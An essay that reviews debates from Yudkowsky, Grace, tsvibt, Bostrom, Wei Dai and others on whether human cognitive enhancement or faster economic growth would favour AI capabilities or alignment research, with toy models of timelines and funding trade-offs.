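In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), Yudkowsky argued against a general speed-up. "FAI" stands for friendly AI, meaning AI that is safe for humanity. He thought that friendly AI would require more mathematics and insight, with each step depending on earlier ones, so hiring more people would not speed it up much. Unfriendly AI could come from many teams working in parallel and combining whatever pieces worked, and it would probably also benefit more from raw computing power. Faster growth would therefore help unfriendly AI more, by providing more researchers and computers. Yudkowsky would have preferred unfriendly AI to be due in 2055 rather than 2035.

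He was asking whether a good person should avoid opportunities to increase economic growth, and he was reluctant to publish his own ideas for increasing it. He did not recommend a campaign to slow the world economy, and thought one would have very small effects and could be risky.

One commenter thought the argument required so many claims that the chance of all of them being true was below 1%. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event, even the moon landing, look impossible by listing enough supposedly necessary conditions. This is a fair criticism of the commenter's method, but it isn't evidence that friendly AI is harder to divide among many researchers. Another commenter observed that institutions such as peer review already let people work in parallel on problems that seem to require one step after another. A third argued that more money would make little difference to chip research,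 which already had so much, whereas growth might help friendly AI research more because it had so little.

*Economic growth and parallelization of work*, Grace's reply, accepts Yudkowsky's assumptions but argues that growth has the opposite effect. Unless the population also grows, economic growth means that each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done separately, each starting from ignorance. Growth is therefore more like giving every researcher extra time, which should favor work that must proceed step by step.

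Her reply applies even better to some kinds of enhancement than to economic growth. A drug that let researchers think faster or make fewer mistakes would help each of them get further along a chain of ideas. Genetic selection would do some of this too, but it would also increase the number of people able to do research, and Yudkowsky expected extra researchers to help unfriendly AI more than friendly AI. He would therefore have reason to prefer a few much better researchers to many slightly better ones, if the total gain in research ability were the same.

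The order of events also matters. One commenter imagined that genetic engineering would produce many people with extremely high IQs in 15 years, and that they would dominate AI research after another 15 or so. Faster economic growth would make AGI more likely to arrive before they grew up. Someone who expects such people to build safer AI should therefore want slow growth while they are children, even if those children would later speed up research themselves. This fits Yudkowsky's more recent support for amplification, which assumes that somebody first delays AI.

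Another commenter wished Charles Babbage had built his mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, because people would then have begun programming, and thinking about AI safety, long before they had powerful hardware. The example supports the idea that developing AI with more ideas and less hardware would be safer, but it is hard to apply now that the hardware exists.

### How capabilities research could gain more

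*HIA and X-risk part 2*, tsvibt's 2026 list of possible harms, contains the most detailed case against Bostrom's fourth premise. It is the counterpart to the 2025 list of benefits.

According to this list, the nature of the work favors capabilities research over alignment research. A researcher trying to make AI more capable can run many experiments and quickly see which ones worked. One success often leads to others, because the same training method can work with many designs and data sets. Advances in hardware, mathematics and neuroscience also help. Alignment researchers often make progress by finding out why a whole class of solutions cannot work, and such discoveries are harder to combine.

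tsvibt compares alignment with P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians have shown that certain types of argument cannot answer it, and somebody who does not know these results will probably waste time on one of them. Alignment researchers similarly have to understand most of the known obstacles before they can contribute. New people therefore duplicate one another's efforts more often than they do in capabilities research.

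Alignment may also depend more on traits that IQ tests measure poorly, such as patience, humility about one's own ideas and the habit of looking for ways a system could fail. If progress requires both intelligence and these traits, raising intelligence alone would help less.

From these differences, tsvibt infers that alignment would benefit mainly from more people who are extremely intelligent, whereas capabilities research would also benefit from more people who are merely quite intelligent. This is a problem for modest enhancement, which would add far more quite intelligent people than extremely intelligent ones, but it would increase the number of extremely intelligent people by a larger proportion. If everyone gained 6 IQ points, there would be 2.4 times as many people above 130 and 5 times as many above 160. If capabilities research could use anyone above 130 and alignment only people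 above 160, alignment's pool of talent would grow by the larger factor. So alignment being the harder problem does not by itself show that enhancement would favor capabilities.

Financial incentives could still reverse this by drawing enhanced people into capabilities research, however well suited they were to alignment. AI companies reward people who make systems more capable, while much of the benefit of alignment goes to strangers and future generations, who don't pay for the work. Stopping dangerous research brings even less reward.

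Regulation may benefit least from enhancement. Policymakers need time to understand the danger, negotiate and deal with lobbying, and most of this work does not require brilliant new ideas. The people doing it would mostly be too old to have benefited from genetic selection. Regulators could keep up with slightly faster AI research for a while and then suddenly lose control, as tsvibt thinks tends to happen with tax evasion and pirated media. Enhancement might also cause conflicts within or between countries that distract governments from AI.

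This is a serious problem for the idea of an equal speed-up. Even if AI and alignment research sped up equally, parliaments and treaty negotiations would not. If AI arrives three years sooner, there are three fewer years to develop regulation, and smarter scientists cannot make up for that by working faster on something else.

tsvibt also suggests that the first people to use enhancement may be unusually willing to break rules. A government that ignored international pressure against enhancement might ignore a treaty on AI, and reckless parents might raise reckless children. That could matter for a small early group, especially one that was controversial or persecuted. It would matter much less if a large share of parents used embryo selection, which is also when enhancement would have the most effect on research.

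One argument on the list does not depend on capabilities research gaining more than alignment research. If AI is on course to arrive before anyone knows how to control it, speeding up both equally only brings the disaster forward (the second row of the race table). An advocate of enhancement has to show either that it would change the order, or that alignment research already has a fair chance of finishing first and enhancement would improve that chance.

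### Narrow targets and easy harm

The 2025 list argues that enhancement would favor good outcomes because they are harder to achieve than bad ones. In tsvibt's example of surgery, anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but helping the patient requires knowing where to cut, what to do next and how to care for the wound. Similarly, making a pile of nuclear material melt down is easier than getting usable energy from it. If an AI that people want is a much narrower target than an AI that works, extra understanding should help more with building the one people want.

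The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2008. They argued that scientific progress makes weapons of mass destruction easier to produce, so that even a small group or one deranged individual could eventually cause a catastrophe. Cognitive enhancement would speed up this progress and help people apply it. They saw this as a reason against enhancement unless extensive moral improvement accompanied it, and thought effective biological methods of moral improvement were probably a long way off. They did not claim that this reason outweighed the benefits of enhancement.

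Both arguments are compatible with the claim that causing harm is easier than doing good, but they rest on different assumptions about how much ability serious harm requires. Suppose that anyone with an average IQ can already build a certain weapon. A 6-point gain for everyone would increase the number of people above the old average by only about 30%, and the extra ability would mostly help people with harder tasks, such as designing a defense. If building the weapon takes an IQ above 145, the same gain would make 3.5 times as many people capable of it. The number of people at that level who could work on defenses would grow by the same factor, but one successful attacker might be enough to cause serious harm.

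Persson and Savulescu have the better argument about deliberate attacks with new weapons, because the need for great technical ability can still be an obstacle to mass murder. For AI, tsvibt's argument is more convincing. Unenhanced people have already made AI very capable without solving the control problem, so a shortage of exceptional minds does not seem to be protecting anyone from dangerous AI and may be part of why the problem remains unsolved.

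Broad access might also help society restrain the dangerous minority. tsvibt argues that a technology available to everyone strengthens the majority who enforce rules as well as the few who break them. A stronger majority helps more against misconduct it can detect and stop in time than against a single fatal attack.

Enhancement could also reduce other dangers. HotAir's *The case for radically enhancing humanity*, an excerpt from a longer article, argues that a smarter population might respond better to infectious diseases, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and might even recognize dangers that no unenhanced person could understand. The calculation of state risks left out benefits of this kind, which reduce the danger in each year as well as the number of years. They would come slowly if they depended on genetic selection, and they do not apply to the step to superintelligence.

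### Whether smarter people would recognize the danger

Enhancement could also make AI safer by changing what people decide to build. tsvibt thinks smarter leaders of capabilities research would be more likely to understand how dangerous their work is. Somebody who has understood exponential growth since childhood can look at the first thousand cases of a pandemic and immediately see how worried to be. A person who knows how viruses spread will recoil from a needle that has just been in someone with HIV, even though they can't see the danger. A better understanding of AI might make its dangers feel just as real.

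Leaders would also find it harder to dismiss warnings. A researcher can now tell themselves that critics do not understand the technology. This would be less comfortable if many people were obviously cleverer and better informed about AI, and nearly all of them said nobody should build AGI. But tsvibt concedes that very clever people can also deceive themselves. The argument also depends on these people agreeing with tsvibt about the danger.

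A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* calculated that about 11 million people already have IQs above 145, and said that almost none of them were trying to reduce the risk from AI. The mathematician Terence Tao was given as an example of someone who was not. Ten years earlier such people might never have thought about the risk, but the commenter argued that this was no longer an excuse. The commenter concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic competence, the ability to recognize which problems matter most and act accordingly. If so, enhancement might create harder strategic problems without producing many more people able to solve them.

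tsvibt replied that 11 million was too high, because it applied the average IQ of rich, healthy countries to the whole world. With a global average of 90, the figure would be about one million. The commenter's later estimate, based on different averages for different regions, was 7.5 million. The objection works about as well with any of these numbers.

tsvibt agreed that it was a good question how strategically competent people would be after widespread enhancement, and was still thinking about it. tsvibt expected to conclude that enhancement was very valuable, but that good parenting, influencing traits other than intelligence, and a healthier intellectual culture for enhanced children to grow up in were valuable too.

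The 2026 list compares raising intelligence alone to suddenly giving a three-year-old an adult's strength. The result would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control, in which case it might do little damage. The earlier list already included a reply to this concern, which is that judgement and wisdom are difficult cognitive tasks, so intelligence should help with them. That is probably true to some extent, but the commenter's example suggests that intelligence may help only a little, at least among people who have grown up with today's incentives.

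Enhancement would affect the race between AI safety and AI capabilities by changing the balance of talent between the two fields. The number of very clever people who ignore AI risk is not quite the right evidence for this, because most very clever people do not work on AI capabilities either. If enhancement doubled the number of very able people without changing their preferences, both fields would gain in the same proportion, and the safety argument would depend on which field made better use of them.

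A small change in researchers' preferences could greatly change the size of the safety field, because far more people work on capabilities. Suppose that 98 of every 100 very able AI researchers work on capabilities and two work on safety. If greater intelligence led one of the 98 to switch, safety research would gain 50% more people and capabilities research would lose about 1%. If one of the two safety researchers switched instead, the number working on safety would halve.

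## What the claim implied for funding enhancement

People who agreed that smarter humans would build AI sooner disagreed about whether to fund cognitive enhancement. Bostrom supported it even though it would speed up AI, while others supported it only if somebody delayed AI in the meantime.

### Different priorities from the same claim

In The Conversation, Bostrom described enhancing people first as perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence. He preferred that a "more competent breed of human" oversee the transition, even if it came sooner, because he expected smarter builders to have more foresight. In a *Washington Post* interview excerpted in Afflictor's *Our Progress Might Also Be Different If We Were Smarter*, he said that people should not judge enhancement solely by its effect on AI. He also thought smarter people would make a different kind of progress, with more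 insight and less blind trial and error.

He did not want safety research to wait for these people. His article in The Conversation ends by recommending that the best mathematicians of the present generation work on the control problem. Someone who shared his views would fund both enhancement and safety research, but would need further arguments to decide how much to spend on each.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, put much more weight on delay. In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011), he argued that there must be some level of intelligence below which people have almost no chance of building friendly AI. Humans seemed to him just barely smart enough to build an unfriendly AI, and he thought it would be surprising if building a friendly one required the same level of intelligence. He therefore proposed investing in cloning or embryo selection to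 produce many more people of von Neumann's ability, which he put at an IQ of 180 or above. People worried about AI would try to delay all significant work on it until these people had grown up and could work on friendly AI.

One commenter objected that people build things with knowledge as well as intelligence, and knowledge accumulates, so a species barely clever enough to invent windmills might eventually build space shuttles. This is a good objection given unlimited time, but the discussion was about the next hundred years or so. Another commenter thought economic and political pressure would produce unfriendly AI within a few decades, before anyone could raise a generation of geniuses. Someone replied that friendly AI would probably come too late as well, since it is at least as hard to build as unfriendly AI. The difficulty of making people smarter is not tied to the difficulty of AI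 in this way, so in 2011 it was reasonable to hope that enhancement might be easier.

At the time, Yudkowsky held nearly the opposite view. A comment on Dai's post quotes Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter, where he wrote that he would be pleasantly surprised if augmented humans built a friendly AI first, but that "it would be difficult to convince me to slow down". He thought holding back from work on friendly AI could help only in a small range of cases, and could be fatal if AI turned out to be easier than enhancement. Dai answered that work on friendly AI could also do harm, by diverting resources from enhancement and helping unfriendly AI arrive first.

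A participant in *SRG 4* was more cautious in 2014. They wanted somebody to study how efficiently money could speed up techniques such as iterated embryo selection, since people smart enough to solve existential risk would be very valuable. But so little money was going into AI risk at the time that the participant was "pretty sure" none of it should go to enhancement, though more academic support for work on existential risk might change that. Someone replied that smarter people also have more dangerous ideas, and that plenty of money was already going into the underlying biology, partly because farmers want better animals.

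### Too late and in time

The value of funding enhancement depends mainly on when enhanced people start work, when AI would otherwise arrive, how the extra talent divides between safety and capabilities, and whether anyone can restrict access to the technology. The last two factors matter only if enhanced people are at work before AI arrives.

Suppose a foundation starts funding genetic enhancement now, and the first strongly enhanced children are born in 2036. AI arrives in 2045, when they are nine, and they start work in 2057. Their work comes too late to speed up AI or make it safer, so the accelerator claim is no reason to oppose the programme, nor is Bostrom's hope for better AI builders a reason to fund it. Apart from any effect on the demand for AI, the programme affects AI risk mainly by using money the foundation could have spent on something else.

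Suppose that when the enhanced people start work, AI is 30 years away and a solution to the control problem is 33 years away. There are 980 capabilities researchers and 20 safety researchers. Enhancement adds 50 researchers as good as the existing ones, and each field progresses at a rate proportional to its number of researchers.

| How the 50 divide (capabilities / safety) | AI arrives after | Solution arrives after |
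|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 30 years | 33 years |
| 49 / 1 | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| 47 / 3 | 28.6 | 28.7 |
| 46 / 4 | 28.7 | 27.5 |
| 0 / 50 | 30 | 9.4 |

If the enhanced researchers choose their fields as researchers do now, one of the 50 goes into safety, and AI still arrives before the safety problem is solved. With four in safety, the problem is solved more than a year before AI arrives, even though the other 46 are helping to build AI faster. The programme can therefore be worth funding even if most of the people it produces work on capabilities. But researchers duplicate one another's efforts in practice, so four would be only just enough.

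Enhancement would be hard to restrict to safety researchers. Nobody can assign an embryo to a career, and it would be hard to keep a drug that made researchers much better from companies with money to spend. Restricting access is still tempting because, as the last row shows, the solution would arrive two decades before AI if only safety researchers benefited.

Some supporters of enhancement would not want such restrictions anyway. One reason is tsvibt's argument that broad access strengthens the majority who enforce society's rules. In *New cause area*, a 2026 EA Forum post, tsvibt wants the technology to be cheap, legal and widespread, and opposes pressuring parents to use it for the supposed good of humanity. A funder with these principles has to rely on enhanced people choosing safety work for themselves.

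### The reversal test

tsvibt also has an argument for enhancement that does not require any of these estimates. It uses the reversal test, which Bostrom helped devise for debates about enhancing intelligence. Someone who opposes raising a quantity should consider whether lowering it would be better. If neither change would help, the present level must happen to be the best one, and the opponent should be able to explain why. Otherwise the objection may be no more than a preference for the way things are. tsvibt applies the test in three steps:

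1. Making many people less smart would not decrease existential risk.
2. It is not very plausible that the current level of intelligence is the best one for existential risk.
3. Increasing intelligence would therefore probably decrease existential risk.

tsvibt concedes that this is not actually a proof. The first step is the weakest, because the accelerator claim gives people a reason to reject it. If smarter people would build AI sooner, less intelligent people would build it later or not at all. Someone who regards AI as by far the greatest danger might welcome that, much as Yudkowsky wished in 2013 for slower economic growth. Such a person is not biased toward the present level of intelligence, so the test has no force against them.

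The answer may also depend on when intelligence falls. A less intelligent population in 1900 might have taken centuries longer to invent computers. Today, companies already have the chips and algorithms, and lower intelligence might mostly hinder the people trying to make AI safe. The first step is therefore more plausible now than before computers existed.

Another difficulty comes from Dai, who thought it safe to assume that the risk of accidentally building an unfriendly AI first rises with the builders' intelligence and then falls. People far below a certain level cannot build AI at all, while those far above it avoid the mistakes. If humanity is still on the rising side of that curve, an extra 5 IQ points might increase the risk while an extra 50 reduced it. The reversal test cannot distinguish these cases because it gives only a direction, not a size. This matters to funders because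 embryo selection currently offers gains of the smaller kind.

tsvibt has a further reply to people who fear that enhancement would supply more capabilities researchers. If society turns so many clever people into a danger, that is itself a central source of risk, and fixing it will also take brainpower. tsvibt even doubts the sincerity of critics who make this objection but do not work on fixing society. That seems unfair. A critic can reasonably think that the problem is too hard to fix and still not want to make it worse.

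### Halting AI first

By 2023, Yudkowsky no longer wanted to build AI first. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, an essay for *Time* that March, he called for a worldwide shutdown of the largest AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that if he could write the laws, he might exempt AI systems trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, and not on internet text, but he would drop this exemption if it complicated the shutdown.

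The next year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, explained more of the plan in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, believed that humanity should enhance people, for example by uploading their minds to computers, and let the smarter people work out alignment, rather than attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. This is close to Dai's strategy, though Dai still treated building friendly AI directly as an option worth comparing.

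Yudkowsky and Soares gave their reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?* (2025), part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think alignment is possible, but that current researchers' belief that they have a solution is poor evidence that they do. Alchemists similarly could not tell real progress toward making gold from an attractive theory. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice their own rationalizations and expect an idea to work only when it would. This argument resembles Bostrom's about foresight, but requires much larger gains in ability. It also assumes that greater intelligence would bring better judgement, which is uncertain.

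They are less worried than some other writers about the enhanced people themselves, who would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, but they still take the possibility of a power grab seriously. They would want the people chosen to be visibly altruistic from the start, and their intelligence to be raised slowly in an institution with well-designed incentives. This describes enhancement for a selected team, which is much narrower than the broad access tsvibt wants.

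Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies have to stop before enhancement can help. They write that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development", and that it will not save anyone from a breakthrough in 2028 or 2032. They argue that even researchers well past Einstein's level would need years or decades, and would probably lose a six-year race against the rest of the AI industry. Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend exploring other options during the halt, and they invite people who dislike enhancement to support the halt anyway.

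A strict halt would remove most of the worry that enhancement would accelerate AI. Smarter people can bring AI forward only by doing research that leads to it, and nobody would be doing that research during the halt. The extra talent could still work on alignment, and funders would no longer have to worry that most of it would go to AI development.

If some AI research continues despite a ban, enhancement can bring AI forward. Suppose that AI is ten years away at the ordinary pace of research, and that a ban cuts the pace to a tenth, so that AI is 100 years away. If enhanced people start work in year 30 and double the pace of both the illegal research and the work on alignment, AI arrives in year 65, 35 years earlier than it would have without them. Without the ban, AI would have arrived before they were old enough to work on it. Under the ban, alignment researchers would do the same amount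 of work before AI arrived with or without enhancement, but with enhancement governments would have 35 fewer years to strengthen the ban.

That example probably exaggerates the danger, because a ban would make the banned research a less attractive career. More of the new talent should then go into safety. But in the *FAQ*, tsvibt expects that a ban would probably not stop the search for fundamentally new ideas, the kind of AI research that enhancement would help most. Enhanced people might, however, find ways to keep a stronger ban in force.

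A pause also has to be used for something. tsvibt compares a pause without a longer-term plan to bailing water out of a boat without patching the hull. If enhancement is the only lasting way out, having it a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause a year longer. A developer of gene-editing methods gave a similar reason for continuing in a comment on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a discussion of a 2025 interview with Yudkowsky. The developer still thought that smart people working now were the most likely to solve alignment, but that it would be unfortunate to get a pause and not be ready to use it. The developer's company was working on making many edits at once, which could help with both embryos and adults.

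According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because if progress is gradual, leaders will be able to see the danger in existing systems without having to extrapolate. His argument is weaker if progress is fast, which is also when enhancement would most need the extra time a halt would provide.

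### The dispute over timing

The most common objection in 2026 was that enhancement would come too late. A commenter on *New cause area* wrote that an enhanced child born today would need at least 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. If AGI arrived within 15 years, the child would miss the critical period.

tsvibt concedes this, but argues that genetic enhancement is still worth accelerating. Even on what tsvibt calls pretty aggressive timelines, having a way out in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce existential risk by "like a percentage point or something". The underlying rule comes from *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), also by tsvibt. If a plan would prevent catastrophe once complete, then finishing it n years sooner reduces the risk by roughly f × n, where f is the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe around that time.

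The *FAQ* works through two cases, in which AGI has a 5% or a 10% chance of arriving each year if it has not arrived already. With a yearly chance of h, the probability that it arrives between years 40 and 50 is

(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

The same formula gives results for slower and faster timelines:

| Yearly chance of AGI | Median arrival | Chance of arrival between years 40 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
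| 2% | 34 years | 8.2% |
| 5% | 14 years | 5.2% |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.0% |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.01% |

This calculation looks 40 years ahead, so it already allows for the 20 to 25 years that a child takes to grow up, and that delay does not refute it. The disagreement is about how likely the world is to reach year 40 without AGI. Assuming the same chance of AGI every year gives the forecast a long tail of late arrivals. A bell curve with an average of seven years and a standard deviation of five would instead put the chance of reaching year 40 without AGI at less than one in a billion.

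The calculation also assumes that AGI is always catastrophic and that enhancement always prevents the catastrophe. If AGI were catastrophic half the time and enhanced people had a 20% chance of preventing it, the benefit in the 5% case would fall from 5.2 percentage points to about 0.5. Few funders could bring enhancement forward by ten years, and bringing it forward by one year would be worth about a tenth as much. tsvibt acknowledges that some of the model's background assumptions are "rather questionable".

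Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes how likely each date for AGI is from how much a strategy would achieve if that date were correct. Genetic enhancement would achieve almost nothing if AGI came early, so nearly all of its value comes from the late dates. It can still be a good investment for someone who thinks the late dates are unlikely, if other strategies would do little good on the early dates. tsvibt thinks this is true, because alignment is too hard to solve in five or even fifteen years. Someone more hopeful about alignment should give less to enhancement.

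The possibility of a halt may be a better reason to expect a long wait than the tail of an ordinary forecast. Suppose a halt has a 10% chance of happening, is equally likely to end at any time between 20 and 70 years from now, and is soon followed by AGI. The chance of a halt that ends between years 40 and 50 is then 2%. That is twice the figure in the table for someone who expects AGI in about seven years, so such a person might support enhancement mainly as preparation for a halt.

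tsvibt also thinks that people are too confident in early dates. Already in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), tsvibt wanted some people to work on what would help if AGI took 20 or 50 years, alongside those preparing for the next ten. The *FAQ* argues that current AI systems got most of their abilities by copying what humans had already worked out, and that they still lag well behind humans at learning from few examples and at forming good new concepts. It also expects AI to do little to speed up the most important kinds of research, because writing code is not what holds them back. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before makes a wait of 40 years look less likely, but it does not settle whether AI can find whatever new ideas are still missing.

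Ord gave the longer dates some support in a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, when he said that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. But that is far short of 40 years, and AGI in 2040 would still arrive before a child conceived today had finished school.

One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* wrote that enhancement was "very clearly" going to be much slower than superintelligence. tsvibt disagreed, saw a substantial chance that there was enough time for genetic enhancement, and added that brain implants or signalling molecules could in theory be much faster. No method has yet produced large gains in adults.

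### What else the money could do

A funder also has to compare enhancement with other ways of reducing risk. In this comparison, tsvibt's main argument for enhancement is that hardly anyone works on it. The *FAQ* asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the third working to accelerate human intelligence amplification. The numbers are rhetorical, but an early contributor to a small field can often make more difference than a late contributor to a large one, provided the small field can affect the outcome in time.

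The critic who raised the 20-to-25-year delay found the case for a ten-year acceleration partially convincing, and suggested treating enhancement as a "secondary strategy" that receives some of the money as a hedge. The critic would build aligned AI first, then use it to develop enhancement faster and more safely. That order makes sense for someone who expects alignment to succeed, but Yudkowsky and tsvibt want enhanced people because they expect it to fail.

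Others on the EA Forum opposed the idea for ethical reasons. One commenter argued that repeatedly reopening discussions of eugenics damages the movement's reputation in global health and drives away members of groups that eugenics has harmed. Another thought that a country with enhancement could come to treat a neighbor without it as inferior, whatever the developers intended. tsvibt distinguishes giving parents a choice from eugenics, and wants a wide public discussion before society decides how to use the technology. Even a funder who cares only about AI risk should consider these harms, since a scandal could take money and recruits away from safety research.

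A commenter suggested the cheapest alternative, saying that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity, can raise IQ for less than $1 per point. tsvibt called this fantastic if true, but wanted more people who are extremely smart, and pointed out that lead can only be removed once. tsvibt underestimated how many extremely smart people a small average gain would add. At $1 a point, a million dollars would give 200,000 children 5 points each. If their average IQ would otherwise have been 100 and all of them gained equally, about 500 more of them would score above 145. If the average would have been 90, about 60 more would. It would be years before any of them were old enough to do research, and many would lack the schooling for it.
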